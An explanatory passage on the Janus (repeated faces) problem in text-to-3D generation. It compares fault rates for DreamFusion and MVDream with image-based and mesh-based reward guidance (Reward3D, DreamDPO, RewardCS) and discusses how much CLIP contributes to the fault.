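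The first stage alone produced a rough shape that was consistent from all sides. The second stage alone produced only a blurry residue, though 1,000 steps is far fewer than most systems use. Feng and colleagues write that their method solves the problem of multiple heads well, and support this with pictures and general quality scores rather than a count of how often the problem occurs.

*DreamCS* reports how many of MVDream's objects had repeated faces or sides, as judged by 60 people using 60 prompts. The paper also tested whether adding a reward model's rating of the object to the guidance helps, as 3DGen-Bench did with 3DGen-Score. Reward3D and DreamDPO learned from people's preferences between rendered images, while *DreamCS*'s own reward model, RewardCS, rates the mesh directly.

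| Added reward | DreamFusion, objects with the fault (%) | MVDream, objects with the fault (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 52 |
| Reward3D (images) | 53 | 44 |
| DreamDPO (images) | 50 | 43 |
| RewardCS (mesh) | 41 | 30 |
| Reward3D and RewardCS | 39 | 28 |

Surprisingly, MVDream did only nine points better than DreamFusion. With 60 objects each, the standard error of that difference is also about nine points, so MVDream's true advantage could be much larger or close to zero. The prompts may have been harder than most, since one was for a blue jay standing on a basket of rainbow macarons. People may also have counted other inconsistencies as repeated faces.

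The mesh-based reward lowered the rates by 20 and 22 points, about twice as much as the image-based ones. This would make sense if the problem comes from judging separate pictures, because a mesh contains all the sides at once. But the training data may also explain part of the difference. RewardCS was trained on more than 30,000 rated meshes, and over 10,000 of these were unfinished objects from methods such as DreamFusion and MVDream, so its training data included many of the faults it was supposed to prevent.

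RewardCS receives a description of each triangle's size, angles and direction, but not its colours. A second nose that sticks out would change this input, but a face painted on the back of a smooth head would not. This may partly explain why 30% of the MVDream objects still had the fault.

### How common the fault still is

The corrected systems from 2025 and 2026 still repeated features on 28% to 64% of their objects. These rates are for older systems with new corrections added, and do not cover generators that learn directly from 3D objects.

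The two studies are also hard to compare because they used different prompts and judges. DreamFusion's rate without corrections is 61% in one and 73% in the other. *DreamCS* notes that the field has no established benchmark for the Janus problem, so even a large difference between papers may come from how each one counted failures.

### CLIP's part in the fault

DreamFusion's bulldog, made with the same caption for every camera angle, is strong evidence that CLIP was not the main cause of repeated faces. Any method that scores each picture separately and adds up the results has the same weakness, because the score for the back cannot depend on whether the front already has a face.

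Avoiding repeated faces and sides requires more information, though not necessarily several images at once. Zero-1-to-3 generates one view at a time, but it receives an image of the object from the starting position and a description of how the camera has moved. A text-to-image model with a view-specific prompt receives only a rough description of the camera's position and no image of the object.

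Dream Fields used the same caption for every view by choice, not because of a limit in CLIP. Zhang and colleagues used CLIP's embeddings to pick out back views, so the embeddings must contain some information about viewpoint. Jain and colleagues could have tried view-specific captions, although it is unclear how well these would have worked.

CLIP probably did worsen one form of the fault, in which extra features are visible in a single picture. A camera halfway between two faces sees parts of both, and such a picture is very unlike ordinary photographs of cats, so a diffusion model should discourage it. CLIP's score has no term for how likely a picture is, and a second face may even make the picture match the caption better. CLIP therefore contributes more to this form than to a complete face on the far side of the head.

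Neither Jain and colleagues nor Lee and Chang report how many of their objects had repeated sides, so there is no rate for CLIP-guided systems to compare with DreamFusion's 61% or 73%.
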